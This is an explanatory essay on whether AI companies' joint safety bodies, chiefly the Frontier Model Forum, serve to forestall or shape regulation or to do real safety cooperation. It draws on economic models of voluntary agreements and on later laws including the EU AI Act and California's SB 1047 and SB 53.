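# AI Companies' Joint Safety Bodies: Regulatory Positioning, Signaling or Real Cooperation

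## The Frontier Model Forum and the charge made at its launch

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit association of companies that build the most advanced general-purpose AI systems. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude) announced it on 26 July 2023. It is a joint safety body, an organisation that competing AI companies set up and fund to work together on safety. A White House accord and a plan for an industry standards authority followed in 2026. Critics suspected from the start that the founders wanted to prevent legislation, influence it, or look responsible without giving up much. Defenders answer that the Forum does safety work that no company would do alone.

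### The launch

Binding rules on AI looked likely in the summer of 2023. The European Union was close to finishing its broad AI Act. In Washington, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had planned nine panels, starting in September, to prepare senators for legislation. CNN (2023) described the Forum as part of a move by AI developers towards voluntary guardrails ahead of the legislative push. The day before the launch, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned a Senate panel that within two to three years AI could help malicious actors build biological weapons.

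Five days earlier, on 21 July, the White House had published voluntary commitments from seven companies. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight commitments. The companies agreed, for example, to let outside experts test their models for dangerous abilities, to guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) against theft, and to publish reports on what each major new model can and cannot do. President Biden called the commitments real and concrete in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), but they carried no penalties.

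The four founders set out the Forum's objectives in a joint announcement published by Anthropic (2023). The Forum would advance safety research, including standardised tests that outsiders could run. It would identify best practices for developing and releasing models, and share knowledge about risks with policymakers, academics, civil society and other companies. It would also support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. For the first year, the founders planned to concentrate on best practices, research and information sharing, with the research focusing first on a public library of tests and benchmarks. They had yet to establish a charter, governance, funding or an advisory board, which they promised would include people from a range of backgrounds.

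Membership was open to organisations that developed and deployed frontier models, showed a strong commitment to the safety of those models, and contributed to the Forum's joint work and upkeep. The founders defined a frontier model as a large machine-learning model that can perform a wide variety of tasks and is more capable than the most advanced existing models. Taken literally, this definition excludes every model already on the market. Similarly, where the White House commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to generative models more powerful overall than the current frontier. Their examples of that frontier included GPT-4 and Claude 2.

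The Forum later replaced this definition. Its *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months, so it now covers current products. The entry conditions also became more specific. According to *Membership*, the Forum asks applicants for published guidelines on evaluating and mitigating risks, evidence of review processes that can delay or suspend a release, and at least three years of financial support.

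The Forum has 501(c)(6) status, the US tax category for trade associations and chambers of commerce. US law allows such organisations to lobby, but the Forum states that it "does not engage in lobbying". Member companies fund its work through fees, and an operating board of their representatives oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole.

### What the critics said

Much of the early criticism concerned self-regulation. The *Financial Times* report *Major AI companies form group to research, keep control of AI* (2023) quoted Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, who called the companies' reassurances "an attempt to avoid regulation; to assert the ability to self-regulate" and wanted government to constrain the companies. Bender added that fears of machines taking over distracted people from data theft, surveillance and the spread of gig work. The newspaper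 observed that the Forum's definition of a frontier model focused its work on future systems rather than on copyright, data protection and privacy, which regulators were already dealing with.

Bender was speaking of the companies' reassurances in general, including the White House pledges of the week before. The trade press carried a blunter charge against the Forum itself. According to PYMNTS's *Big Tech's 'Frontier Model Forum' Tackles 'Responsible AI'*, the *Financial Times* article reported that sceptics saw the new body as a way to avoid stronger government regulation.

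A different worry appeared in *Fortune* on launch day. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, described the Forum as a trade organisation that would try to craft regulation, under a headline suggesting that it might be "the first true A.I. lobby". The announcement had described the more modest aims of sharing knowledge with policymakers and supporting government initiatives. Confino's main source was Mark Fagan, who teaches at Harvard's Kennedy School and has written a book on lobbying. Fagan assumed that nobody who walks into a policymaker's office is an altruist, and said that regulators will always be behind the companies, which know how they built their systems and what data they used. Fagan's view was still milder than the headline. He expected lawmakers to treat the Forum with caution but also make use of it, and thought that they, as the people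 who write the law, were responsible for preventing undue influence.

Brandie Nonnecke, founding director of the CITRIS Policy Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, had made this point about the White House commitments a day before the Forum launched. She said in Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments* (2023) that the companies wanted to help "develop the test by which they will be graded". Tomo Lazovich, a research scientist quoted in Northeastern University's *Leading Tech Companies Sign White House Pledge*, similarly feared that the companies would decide what "safe" means for their own models.

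Other critics thought these voluntary efforts would have little effect. Harrison Dupré, in *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI*, called the Forum "mostly symbolic" because government could not enforce its rules through fines or sanctions, though the article granted that it was a start. Griffin (2023), in *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, wrote that without penalties or a watchdog the promise of safety amounted to a handshake agreement. Linda Griffin worked inside the technology industry, as head of public policy at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. The newsletter item *AI firms agree to voluntary guidelines*, from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, noted that many firms already did much of what the White House commitments called for, which, if true, means that signing changed little for those firms.

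In Marketplace's *Should the AI makers also be the AI regulators?* (2023), Rumman Chowdhury, who led the non-profit Humane Intelligence, compared the Forum to asking oil and gas companies to solve climate change. Chowdhury wanted an independent body that included governments and civil society and whose decisions companies would have to obey. But Chowdhury accepted that companies need a safe space to experiment and share best practices, and supposed that any attempt at collaboration was a step in the right direction.

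### The companies' account and the White House request

When Confino asked the founders for comment, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft pointed to the announcement and Anthropic did not respond. In the announcement, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that companies creating AI are responsible for keeping it safe and under human control. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said that AI's potential to benefit society depends on oversight and governance. Amodei expected the Forum to coordinate best practices and share research. None of the executives offered the Forum as a substitute for law, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had invited government intervention in testimony to Congress in May. In *Moving AI governance forward*, its statement on the White House commitments, OpenAI promised research that could help inform regulation.

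These statements are weak evidence on their own, because a company hoping to avoid a law would also have good reason to make them. The text of the White House commitments is better evidence. Under the second commitment, signatories agree to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing and adopting shared standards and best practices in frontier AI safety. Companies could also use the forum to share information about new capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The Forum's founders plainly drew on this text. Their announcement repeats the White House's examples of society's great challenges, and both documents include a promise to help people understand the "nature, capabilities, limitations, and impact of the technology".

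So the government had asked for something like the Forum. It had also described the commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies said they intended to keep them in force until regulation covering substantially the same issues arrived. On paper, then, the voluntary arrangement was an interim one. That counts against the simplest version of the charge, that the companies thought up the Forum to fend off government.

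It does not refute the charge, because the companies helped shape the request. Bender suggested to Tech Brew that the vagueness of the commitments might reflect what the companies were willing to accept, and that a White House facing a split Congress wanted to look active. The wording also allowed the signatories to join an existing body such as the Partnership on AI, which Google and Microsoft had helped to found in 2016 and whose members came from academia and civil society as well as industry. Four of the seven instead created a body with a narrow membership. This has a practical advantage, since a company is unlikely to describe a newly found weakness in its model to a large and mixed audience, but it also means that nobody outside the industry has a vote.

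People at three of the founding companies had meanwhile co-written a paper that doubted self-regulation would be enough. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper published the same month the Forum launched, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) called industry self-regulation an important first step but judged it "unlikely to provide sufficient protection". They proposed standards that could become legally enforceable, registration and reporting duties to show regulators what developers were doing, and ways of ensuring compliance, possibly including licences. Seven of the 24 authors listed a founding company among their affiliations: Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield at OpenAI, Joslyn Barnhart and Lewis Ho at Google DeepMind, and Eric Horvitz at Microsoft. An eighth, Yonadav Shavit, contributed as an OpenAI contractor. No author listed Anthropic. The acknowledgements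 thank Meserole, who now runs the Forum, for feedback.

The paper is weak evidence about the companies themselves because, according to a note on its first page, authorship implies neither agreement with every claim nor endorsement by an author's employer. But it does show that staff at three of the founding companies could argue publicly for enforceable rules in the month their employers launched a voluntary body. A critic could reply that Nonnecke was worried about just such a licensing regime, designed partly by the leading developers.

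### Three charges and a rival claim

The critics of 2023 often ran together three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that companies use the Forum to forestall regulation, acting voluntarily so that a law does not pass, or passes later or in a weaker form. This makes sense for a company only if it believes government might impose rules should it do nothing. Economists call the tactic preemption, and the AI Now Institute's *What normal Americans, not AI companies, want for AI* uses the verb in that sense to describe technology companies backing modest measures to head off bolder reform. In American law, however, federal preemption means that a federal law displaces state laws. A company might join a safety body to calm legislators and also lobby Congress to override a state's AI law, but evidence of one would not prove the other.

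Some people openly defend forestalling regulation. *AI firms agree to voluntary guidelines* welcomed the prospect that voluntary rules, if companies kept them in good faith, could ease the pressure for top-down control. In a related argument, industry groups told a US government inquiry into AI accountability that official technical standards would soon be out of date and that self-regulatory bodies could adapt faster, according to IAPP's *Spilling the tea on AI accountability*. On this view, the public may be better off without a law if the voluntary rules work.

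Another claim is that the Forum shapes the laws that do pass. The harmful form of this is regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Legislators need to learn how these systems work, and Fagan's asymmetry means that they will often learn it from the developers. That influence becomes capture when the advice serves the developers instead of the public. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of the industry, saw a sign of this in OpenAI's calls for regulation, whose qualifiers, such as a capability threshold, left out everything the company was already selling. The Forum's original definition of a frontier model had the same effect. The Forum says it does not lobby, but its members can lobby individually and cite its publications when they do.

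The claim that the Forum advertises responsibility rests on the idea of cheap talk, which is a message that is free to send and binds no one. Listeners believe such a message only as far as their interests align with the sender's. A careful company and a careless one can both announce that they take safety seriously. A costly signal is an action too expensive for a careless company to copy, such as holding back a profitable product. One test of which kind of message the companies were sending is whether they kept their 2023 commitments.

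The claim opposing all three is that the Forum produces safety knowledge as a shared good. Suppose one company develops a reliable test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. The public would be safer if every developer used it, but the company that paid for it captures only part of the benefit and may prefer to keep it private. Similarly, a company that discovers a way around one model's safeguards has little commercial reason to tell anyone, even though the same method may also work on a rival's model. A body that splits the costs and sets terms for confidential exchange could fix both problems. The critical question for this claim is additionality, meaning how much of the body's output would not have existed without it.

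These claims can all be true at once. A company might join mainly to reassure legislators, while its engineers use the Forum's meetings to exchange information that makes models safer. That work might then improve a statute in some respects, make it favor the members in others, and persuade a few legislators that the matter can wait. An institution can be useful even if its founders had selfish motives, and it can delay a law the public needed even if they were sincere. Motives are also harder to establish than effects, because the best evidence for them is in private correspondence, whereas bills, budgets and publications are mostly public.

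| Claim | Facts that would favour it | Facts that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The Forum forestalls laws | Legislators drop, delay or soften bills and cite the companies' cooperation; members' effort fades once the threat of a law recedes | Strong laws pass on the same subjects with members' support; the effort continues when no law is in prospect |
| It shapes laws | Statutes and official standards adopt its definitions, and these suit members better than smaller rivals or the public | Legislators rely on independent expertise and impose duties that members opposed |
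| It advertises responsibility | Promises stay vague, and members keep mainly the ones that cost little | Members delay releases, publish unflattering results or accept outside checks because they belong |
| It produces shared safety knowledge | Competitors use tests, warnings or research that no member would have produced or released alone | It mostly repackages what members were already doing |

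Some facts fit more than one row. A company may support a bill because it wants regulation or because it wants to avoid a stricter bill, so the bill's contents and the company's earlier lobbying matter more than the endorsement. A bill's failure is also ambiguous, because legislatures drop most bills for reasons unrelated to a safety forum.

A commenter in an online discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, suggested some plainer measures: the Forum's budget, how many full-time staff it has, how many people at the member companies work on its business, and to whom its staff answer. Industry groups range from cheap publicity to powerful independent bodies, the commenter wrote, and a group's existence on paper is little evidence of where it falls. The last of these measures is already known, since the Forum's staff answer to a board of the companies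 that fund it.

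## How voluntary cooperation can forestall a law

The theory of how companies forestall regulation comes mostly from environmental economics. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) reports that companies around the world have signed hundreds of voluntary agreements to cut pollution since the early 1990s. Cutting pollution costs money, so economists wanted to know what the companies got in return. Some possible benefits have little to do with government, since a cleaner factory may waste less and some customers will pay more for a greener product. The companies may also have been avoiding more expensive government measures. Voluntary agreements in the German energy sector followed threats of a carbon tax, and agreements in Norway followed threats of a tax on packaging.

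### The model

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how voluntary action can forestall a law. The model centers on the time and money that people who want a law must spend to learn about the problem, find allies and persuade legislators. They will do so only if they expect the law to be worth it.

In the model, industry first chooses how much voluntary effort to make. The public sees this effort and then decides whether to take on the burden of organising for a law. If it does, a law follows and industry must comply. If it does not, the public gets only the voluntary effort.

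Industry can predict whether the public will campaign for a law. The more companies do voluntarily, the less a law would add, until campaigning for one is no longer worth the effort. A company that cares only about its costs will do just enough to reach that point. It gains nothing by spending more once the law has been forestalled, and if it did less, the law would pass anyway and its effort would be wasted.

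Economists already had models of how an established company keeps a rival out of its market, for instance by building a bigger factory than it needs so that a newcomer would face a price war. Maxwell and colleagues applied this idea to politics, with the public as the possible newcomer. The main difference is that industry keeps the public out of politics by making people better off.

### A worked example

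Suppose each unit of safety is worth 12 to the public, a law would require 5 units, and organising for the law costs 24. Providing x units costs industry x squared, so each unit costs more than the one before, rising from 1 for the first to 9 for the fifth.

If industry does nothing, the public organises. It gets safety worth 60 and pays 24 for the campaign, for a net gain of 36. Industry pays 25.

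Now suppose industry first offers v units voluntarily. A law would add only 5 − v units, so the public organises only if 12(5 − v) is more than 24, or v is below 3. Industry therefore offers 3 units and pays 9 instead of 25. The public gets safety worth 36 and is exactly as well off as it would have been with the law, because the two units of safety it gives up are worth 24 and it saves 24 in organising costs.

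Industry gains 16 in this case and nobody is worse off. This is the respectable argument for forestalling a law, and it does not require the companies to have good motives. But the public gains nothing. If organising costs k, industry offers 5 − k/12 units, and the public nets 60 − k whether or not there is a law. The lower k is, the more safety industry offers, even though it is just as selfish.

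The result changes if the public cannot observe industry's effort. Suppose the public believes it is getting 3 units but industry provides only 1. The public does not organise, and it nets 12 instead of 36. If it had known, it would have organised, because a law would have added 4 units, worth 48 in total, at a cost of 24. In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler similarly argue that when environmental schemes displace a law, the benefits depend on a genuine effort by the companies.

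The cost of organising matters just as much. If it is 60 or more, even a law that added all five units would not be worth campaigning for, so industry has no reason to offer anything.

| Situation | Units of safety | Public's net gain | Industry's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public organises and a law passes | 5 | 36 | 25 |
| Industry offers 3 units and the public accepts | 3 | 36 | 9 |
| The public believes it gets 3 units but gets 1 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
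| Organising costs 60 and industry offers nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is a bad outcome for the public, but voluntary action did not cause it, since there would have been no law in any case. Voluntary action does harm when the cost of organising is low at first and rises later. Suppose the situation lasts two years. A law passed in the first year stays in force, so a single campaign would give the public 5 units in each year and a net gain of 96. Instead, industry offers 3 units and the public, thinking only of the first year, accepts. A change of government then raises the cost of organising to 60, industry stops its effort, and the public gains only 36 over the two years.

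If the public had foreseen this, it would have organised at once, because even five voluntary units in the first year would have been worth only 60. The harm therefore depends on the public mistakenly treating an effort that industry can withdraw as if it were as durable as a law.

The example also suggests why a company might join a voluntary scheme and lobby against a bill at the same time. Lobbying that raises the public's cost of organising makes the voluntary scheme cheaper for industry. If that cost rose from 24 to 36, industry would need to offer only 2 units, which would save it 5.

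### When the law might not pass

In the example, organising always produces a law, but real campaigns often fail, and companies know this. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) studies bargaining under a background threat, which is how likely companies think government is to impose rules if they do nothing. In this model, as Segerson and Wu (2006) describe it, a regulator negotiates with one firm or an industry representative over how much pollution to cut. The model fits the White House commitments of 2023 better than one in which industry moves alone, because the government asked for those commitments.

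In their working paper *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), Segerson and Miceli found that with a single firm, some agreement always benefits both sides. The worked example shows why, if the cost of organising is ignored. If a law requiring 5 units has a 64% chance of passing when talks fail, the public can expect 3.2 units on average, so it gains from any agreement above that level. Industry has a 64% chance of paying 25, an average of 16, which is what 4 units would cost. Both sides therefore prefer any agreement between 3.2 and 4 units to letting the talks fail. If the law has only a 36% chance, this range drops to between 1.8 and 3 units.

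Segerson and Miceli concluded that a greater chance of legislation will generally increase the effort that companies agree to. If the chance is high enough, that effort may even reach the level that is best for society, but this is not guaranteed. Many scholars and officials have concluded that voluntary schemes need a credible threat behind them. Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, cites several who think they work best when the threat is strong.

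Lyon and Maxwell, who helped develop the original model, later showed that this lesson is too simple. In *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (2004), they again assumed that campaigners must pay to organise, but added a chance that the bill fails. They found that a higher chance of the law passing can lead industry to take either more voluntary action or less.

The worked example shows the same pattern if organising costs only 6. When a bill has a 15% chance of passing, campaigners are easily discouraged, and industry can stop them from organising by offering about 1.7 units. This costs industry 2.8, compared with an expected 3.75 if it does nothing and they organise. At a 50% chance, industry would have to offer 4 units at a cost of 16, but the expected cost of doing nothing is only 12.5, so it offers nothing. At 90%, it would have to offer about 4.4 units at a cost of 19.8, which is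 less than the expected 22.5 from doing nothing, so industry is again better off forestalling the campaign.

Lyon and Maxwell suggest that as an issue matures, companies may act early, while a little effort is enough to forestall a law, then go quiet, and then make a second burst of effort when a law is close.

They also considered an industry that does not know how much it would cost its opponents to organise. In simulations where a law would require 0.5 units, greater uncertainty raised the industry's best offer from 0.32 to 0.37 when the average cost of organising was fairly high, because the industry offered a little extra in case its opponents were more capable than they seemed. When the average cost was low, greater uncertainty lowered the best offer from 0.45 to 0.39. The most capable opponents would then have accepted only the full 0.5, so the industry did better by offering less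 and hoping that its opponents were weak.

### Which companies do the work

All of this treats industry as one decision-maker. In practice, if a law would apply to every company, each benefits when the others prevent it, so a company can free-ride by leaving the burden to its competitors.

Dawson and Segerson illustrate this with two identical firms, each emitting 10 units of pollution and earning $100. A regulator wants to reduce their total emissions from 20 units to 16 and will tax them $4 for every unit they emit if they don't do this voluntarily. Cutting emissions costs each firm, in dollars, the square of the number of units it cuts.

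Under the tax, each firm would cut 2 units and keep $64 after paying. If both volunteered, each would cut 2 units and keep $96. If only one volunteered, it would make the whole cut of 4 units and keep $84, while the other would keep the full $100. The only stable outcome is for one firm to make the whole cut, because the other does better by staying out and the volunteer still keeps more than the $64 it would have under the tax.

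The same reasoning applies to a larger industry. Only as many firms take part as are needed to make taking part no worse than paying the tax. If one of them left, the arrangement would collapse and the tax would follow, so they stay. The regulator still gets the reduction it wanted, but at a higher total cost, because a few firms make deep, expensive cuts while the others make none. In the two-firm example, the cuts cost $16 in total when one firm makes them all and $8 when the firms share them.

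Segerson and Miceli were less optimistic, and thought free-riding could make an agreement less likely. Dawson and Segerson's model also has a stable outcome in which nobody starts, if the job is so large that no firm would gain by doing it alone. A trade association could help by getting several firms to commit together, but experience with associations is mixed. Dawson and Segerson cite a 1997 survey by the European Environment Agency, which found that small and medium-sized firms often free-rode on agreements made through trade associations. According to the survey, this might do little damage to environmental results but could make the agreements unstable.

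The free-riding result depends on the threatened policy being a tax. The tax costs firms much more than the pollution cuts themselves, so a few firms are willing to make everyone's share of the cuts to avoid it. If the regulator could instead threaten an ideal rule, under which every firm made an equal cut and paid nothing more, the voluntary scheme would survive only if all the firms joined, and they would gain nothing from it. Most proposed AI laws impose duties rather than taxes. How much free-riding is possible among AI companies therefore depends on how much a law would cost them beyond the safety work itself, for example in paperwork, fines or delayed releases.

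### Evidence from pollution

The theory is right only if companies do more when they feel threatened, and if doing more reduces the demand for a law.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the first of these predictions on releases of toxic chemicals in US states. They had no direct measure of the threat of regulation, so they used membership in conservation groups, reasoning that people who already belong to a group can organise more easily. Firms cut their toxic releases when membership increased, as the model predicts.

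This is useful support, but membership is an imperfect measure. States where many people join conservation groups probably differ in other ways too. Their residents may complain directly to factory managers, and their officials may enforce existing rules more strictly. Either could reduce pollution even if no company was thinking about a future law. The test also doesn't show whether the cuts prevented any legislation.

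Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested the other half of the theory, that people become less keen on government regulation when they learn of a voluntary programme by companies. They ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials, all of whom might demand environmental rules. The Audubon conservation organisation helped them reach the activists. According to Dana and Nadler, the research covered six environmental issues, with proposals such as a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink.

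They did, in all three groups, and fairly modest programmes were enough. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

That last finding does not fit well with the free-riding model, in which a few firms usually do the work and the others stay out. If people respond most to a scheme with full membership, free-riders weaken the protection they enjoy, and the active firms have a reason to recruit them even if they contribute little. The industry also has a reason to prefer a broad scheme with low standards to a narrow one with high standards. For AI, the finding implies that a pledge signed by nearly all the leading developers should do more to reassure legislators than a stricter one signed by two or three.

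The experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than the comparison of toxic releases, because the researchers controlled what people learned about the companies. But they measured only attitudes, and an official who supports a rule less in a survey might still vote for it after an accident or under pressure from a party leader. Modest programmes may have been enough because people judged correctly that a strict law was no longer worth the trouble, as in the worked example, or because they gave the companies too much credit. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing what the programmes achieved.

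### Objections

Voluntary action can also make a law more likely. Once a company has paid for an improvement, a law requiring the same improvement costs it little and may cost its competitors a lot. The company may then gain an advantage by supporting the law, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. Voluntary work can also show legislators that a requirement is practical and give them a text to copy. The basic model leaves out both effects because it treats industry as a single body and assumes that everyone already knows what safety costs.

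Lyon and Maxwell acknowledge that businesses do not always want to prevent regulation, and their model covers only cases where they do. A company's voluntary effort is therefore not enough to show that it is trying to forestall a law. Its statements and actions on the law itself are more informative.

Companies sometimes act voluntarily even when no law seems likely. When Lyon and Maxwell were writing, the administration of George W. Bush rejected mandatory limits on greenhouse gases, yet 28 large companies had joined the Chicago Climate Exchange and promised to cut their emissions by 4% by 2006. The two economists suggest that even a weak threat can be worth heading off, particularly when companies are unsure how capable their opponents are. This may be true, but it makes the theory harder to refute. If both strong and weak threats can produce voluntary effort, and a stronger threat can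 sometimes reduce it, almost any pattern will fit the theory unless researchers can also measure the cost of organising and the chance that a bill passes.

Customers and activists can provide the pressure instead of legislators. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models boycotts alongside government rules and finds that, without an active regulator, firms regulate themselves to prevent or end a boycott. It also finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. The worked example doesn't account for harm from delay, because everything happens in a single round. If the harm grows in the meantime, the public may still lose something by waiting, even if its eventual net benefit is the same.

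The model also includes only one public and one law, whereas AI companies sell the same systems in many places and face legislators in Brussels, Washington and the American states who differ in how easily they can act. An offer that satisfies the US Congress may not satisfy California. Once one large jurisdiction has passed a law, companies have to do much of the work anyway, and continuing it elsewhere adds little expense. Voluntary effort in the United States might then hold steady even as the threat of American legislation recedes, because the European threat remains.

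### Predictions for AI

If AI companies cooperate on safety mainly to forestall regulation, their joint effort should rise when legislation becomes more likely. Announcements, new commitments and spending should cluster around hearings and bills, and should address the subjects of those bills. The launch of the Frontier Model Forum in the summer of 2023 fits this theory, but it also fits the rival explanation that companies and legislators were both reacting to the same rapid progress in AI. The evidence would be stronger if the companies' joint work closely matched the subjects of the bills, or if the companies most exposed to a bill did the most. A quiet period while a bill is moving through a legislature would not refute the theory, because Lyon and Maxwell found that industry may stop trying to forestall a law when its odds of passing are middling.

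Companies' voluntary effort should fall when the threat of a law recedes, if they can withdraw it. Lyon and Maxwell assumed that voluntary effort was an irreversible investment, which is reasonable for a filter on a chimney. Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes staff, computing power and time for each release, and a company can cut it before the next one. Published tests and research papers remain available, so a decline would appear as smaller budgets, fewer staff, shorter testing before release or weaker written policies. Competition could also lead to these cuts, and forestalling a law is the better explanation only if they come when legislation becomes less likely.

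Voluntary effort should also fall short of what a law would require, and by more when it is expensive for the public to organise. In the worked example, the industry offers 3 of the 5 units a law would require when organising costs 24, and 4.5 when it costs 6. The duties left out should be the most expensive ones. In the first case, the two missing units account for 16 of the 25 that the law would have cost the industry. For AI, that would mean companies volunteer to publish policies and share research but not, say, to let an outside authority block a release.

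Legislators have to know about an effort before it can influence them, so a company interested only in forestalling a law would have no reason to do costly safety work that legislators couldn't detect. If competitors privately warn each other about weaknesses in their models, and continue when no bill is in prospect, they probably have some other reason.

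## What happened to AI regulation after the companies began to cooperate

Since July 2023, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed binding laws on frontier models, several of them with the support of Forum members. If cooperation between AI companies forestalls laws, bills should instead have failed or been weakened while lobbyists and officials pointed to what the companies were already doing. This partly describes California in 2024, and the US federal government has relied mainly on voluntary arrangements.

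### The executive order of October 2023

Washington's first binding measure came three months after the Forum's launch. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make AI companies report to the government. A company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to describe the training, how it protected the model's weights, and the results of its safety tests, but the model did not have to pass any. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes only two principal categories of regulation in the order, covering AI and cloud companies.

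The order was modest, but it counts against the simplest version of the claim that cooperation forestalled regulation. The White House had called the voluntary commitments only a first step, and it issued the order within four months of announcing them.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. He had campaigned on a promise to repeal it, calling it dangerous and a hindrance to innovation. The change of party is enough to explain the revocation, whether or not the companies' pledges had made the order seem unnecessary. The worked example, in which a law stays in force once passed, doesn't fit executive orders, which a president can revoke at any time.

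### The European Union's AI Act

The EU AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce any serious risks they find, secure them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

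These duties were nearly dropped. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of such models follow codes of conduct instead, with no sanctions at first. This was an open attempt to replace a law with self-regulation, but much of the pressure for it came from two European developers outside the Forum, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. The European Parliament resisted, and the final text kept the binding duties.

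In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice, which companies may sign to show how they comply with the AI Act. A company that refuses must still obey the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The code divided the members of the Frontier Model Forum, which Amazon and Meta had joined in May 2024.

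### California's SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047 is the best evidence for the claim that the companies' cooperation forestalled regulation. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that broke these rules. The bill would also have created a Board of Frontier Models and required data centres to identify customers buying enough computing power to train such a model.

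Opponents of the bill repeatedly cited voluntary cooperation. OpenAI (2024) wrote to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that frontier models should be regulated federally. As evidence of federal progress, OpenAI listed international declarations, the 2023 executive order and the voluntary commitments that the White House had secured from leading laboratories, including OpenAI. It confused the order with the commitments, saying that it had "signed on to" the order, and wrote that the voluntary commitments "reinforced our existing practices". If so, the commitments had required little that OpenAI was not already doing.

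The California Chamber of Commerce (2024), writing for a coalition of 14 organisations, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto SB 1047. It said many of its members had supported the White House commitments, and it would back "something similar in California by way of an Executive Order or bill next year". Its earlier leaflet to legislators, *Vote “No” on SB 1047* (2024), had presented members' signatures on the commitments as support for a national approach. Two other trade groups, SIIA and CTA (2024), pointed to work with the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that tested models by agreement with their developers. They called this a "sensible way to advance frontier model safety" while the science of measurement was still young.

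The timing is also consistent with regulatory positioning. On 29 August 2024, the week California's legislature passed the bill, the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. But such agreements take time to negotiate, and Anthropic was not trying to stop the bill. Eight days earlier, it had told Newsom that the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Musk supported it, though xAI was outside the Forum.

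Newsom (2024) vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, in a message that did not mention the companies' commitments. He objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power, so it could miss smaller models that were equally dangerous while giving the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was risky. He wrote that safety protocols must be adopted, that consequences for bad actors must be "clear and enforceable", and that California might well have to act alone if Congress did not.

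This is only moderate evidence against the forestalling claim, because a veto message is a public justification and may omit some of the governor's reasons. In the message, the governor did praise the AI Safety Institute's work on guidance, as the trade groups had, and the institute relied on companies' cooperation for access to their models. Voluntary cooperation may therefore have helped make waiting look responsible.

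Newsom had also heard objections to SB 1047 that were unrelated to pledges. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the science and standards the bill relied on were immature, and warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited her concerns in its own request for a veto. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill well-intentioned but ill-informed. Newsom could have vetoed the bill for these reasons even if no AI company had signed a pledge.

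By contrast, Scott Wiener said in his office's statement on the veto that the large laboratories' commitments were admirable but unenforceable, and that such promises "rarely work out well for the public".

### The state laws of 2025 and 2026

Newsom appointed a group of experts to propose a better approach, and Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, in 2025. Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish and follow a frontier safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

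SB 53 turned voluntary practice into law. The office of Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said that several Californian developers already had industry-leading safety practices and that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field". The companies' earlier work helped bring about regulation rather than forestalling it, because it gave the legislature something to copy and made it harder for the companies to call the duties unworkable.

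OpenAI tried to use its voluntary commitments to satisfy state requirements. In a letter to Newsom while SB 53 was pending, Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, recommended that California treat a developer as compliant if it signed a parallel framework such as the EU code or a safety agreement with a US federal agency (Lehane, 2025). He argued that federal agencies could run tests involving sensitive information and national security expertise, which no state could match.

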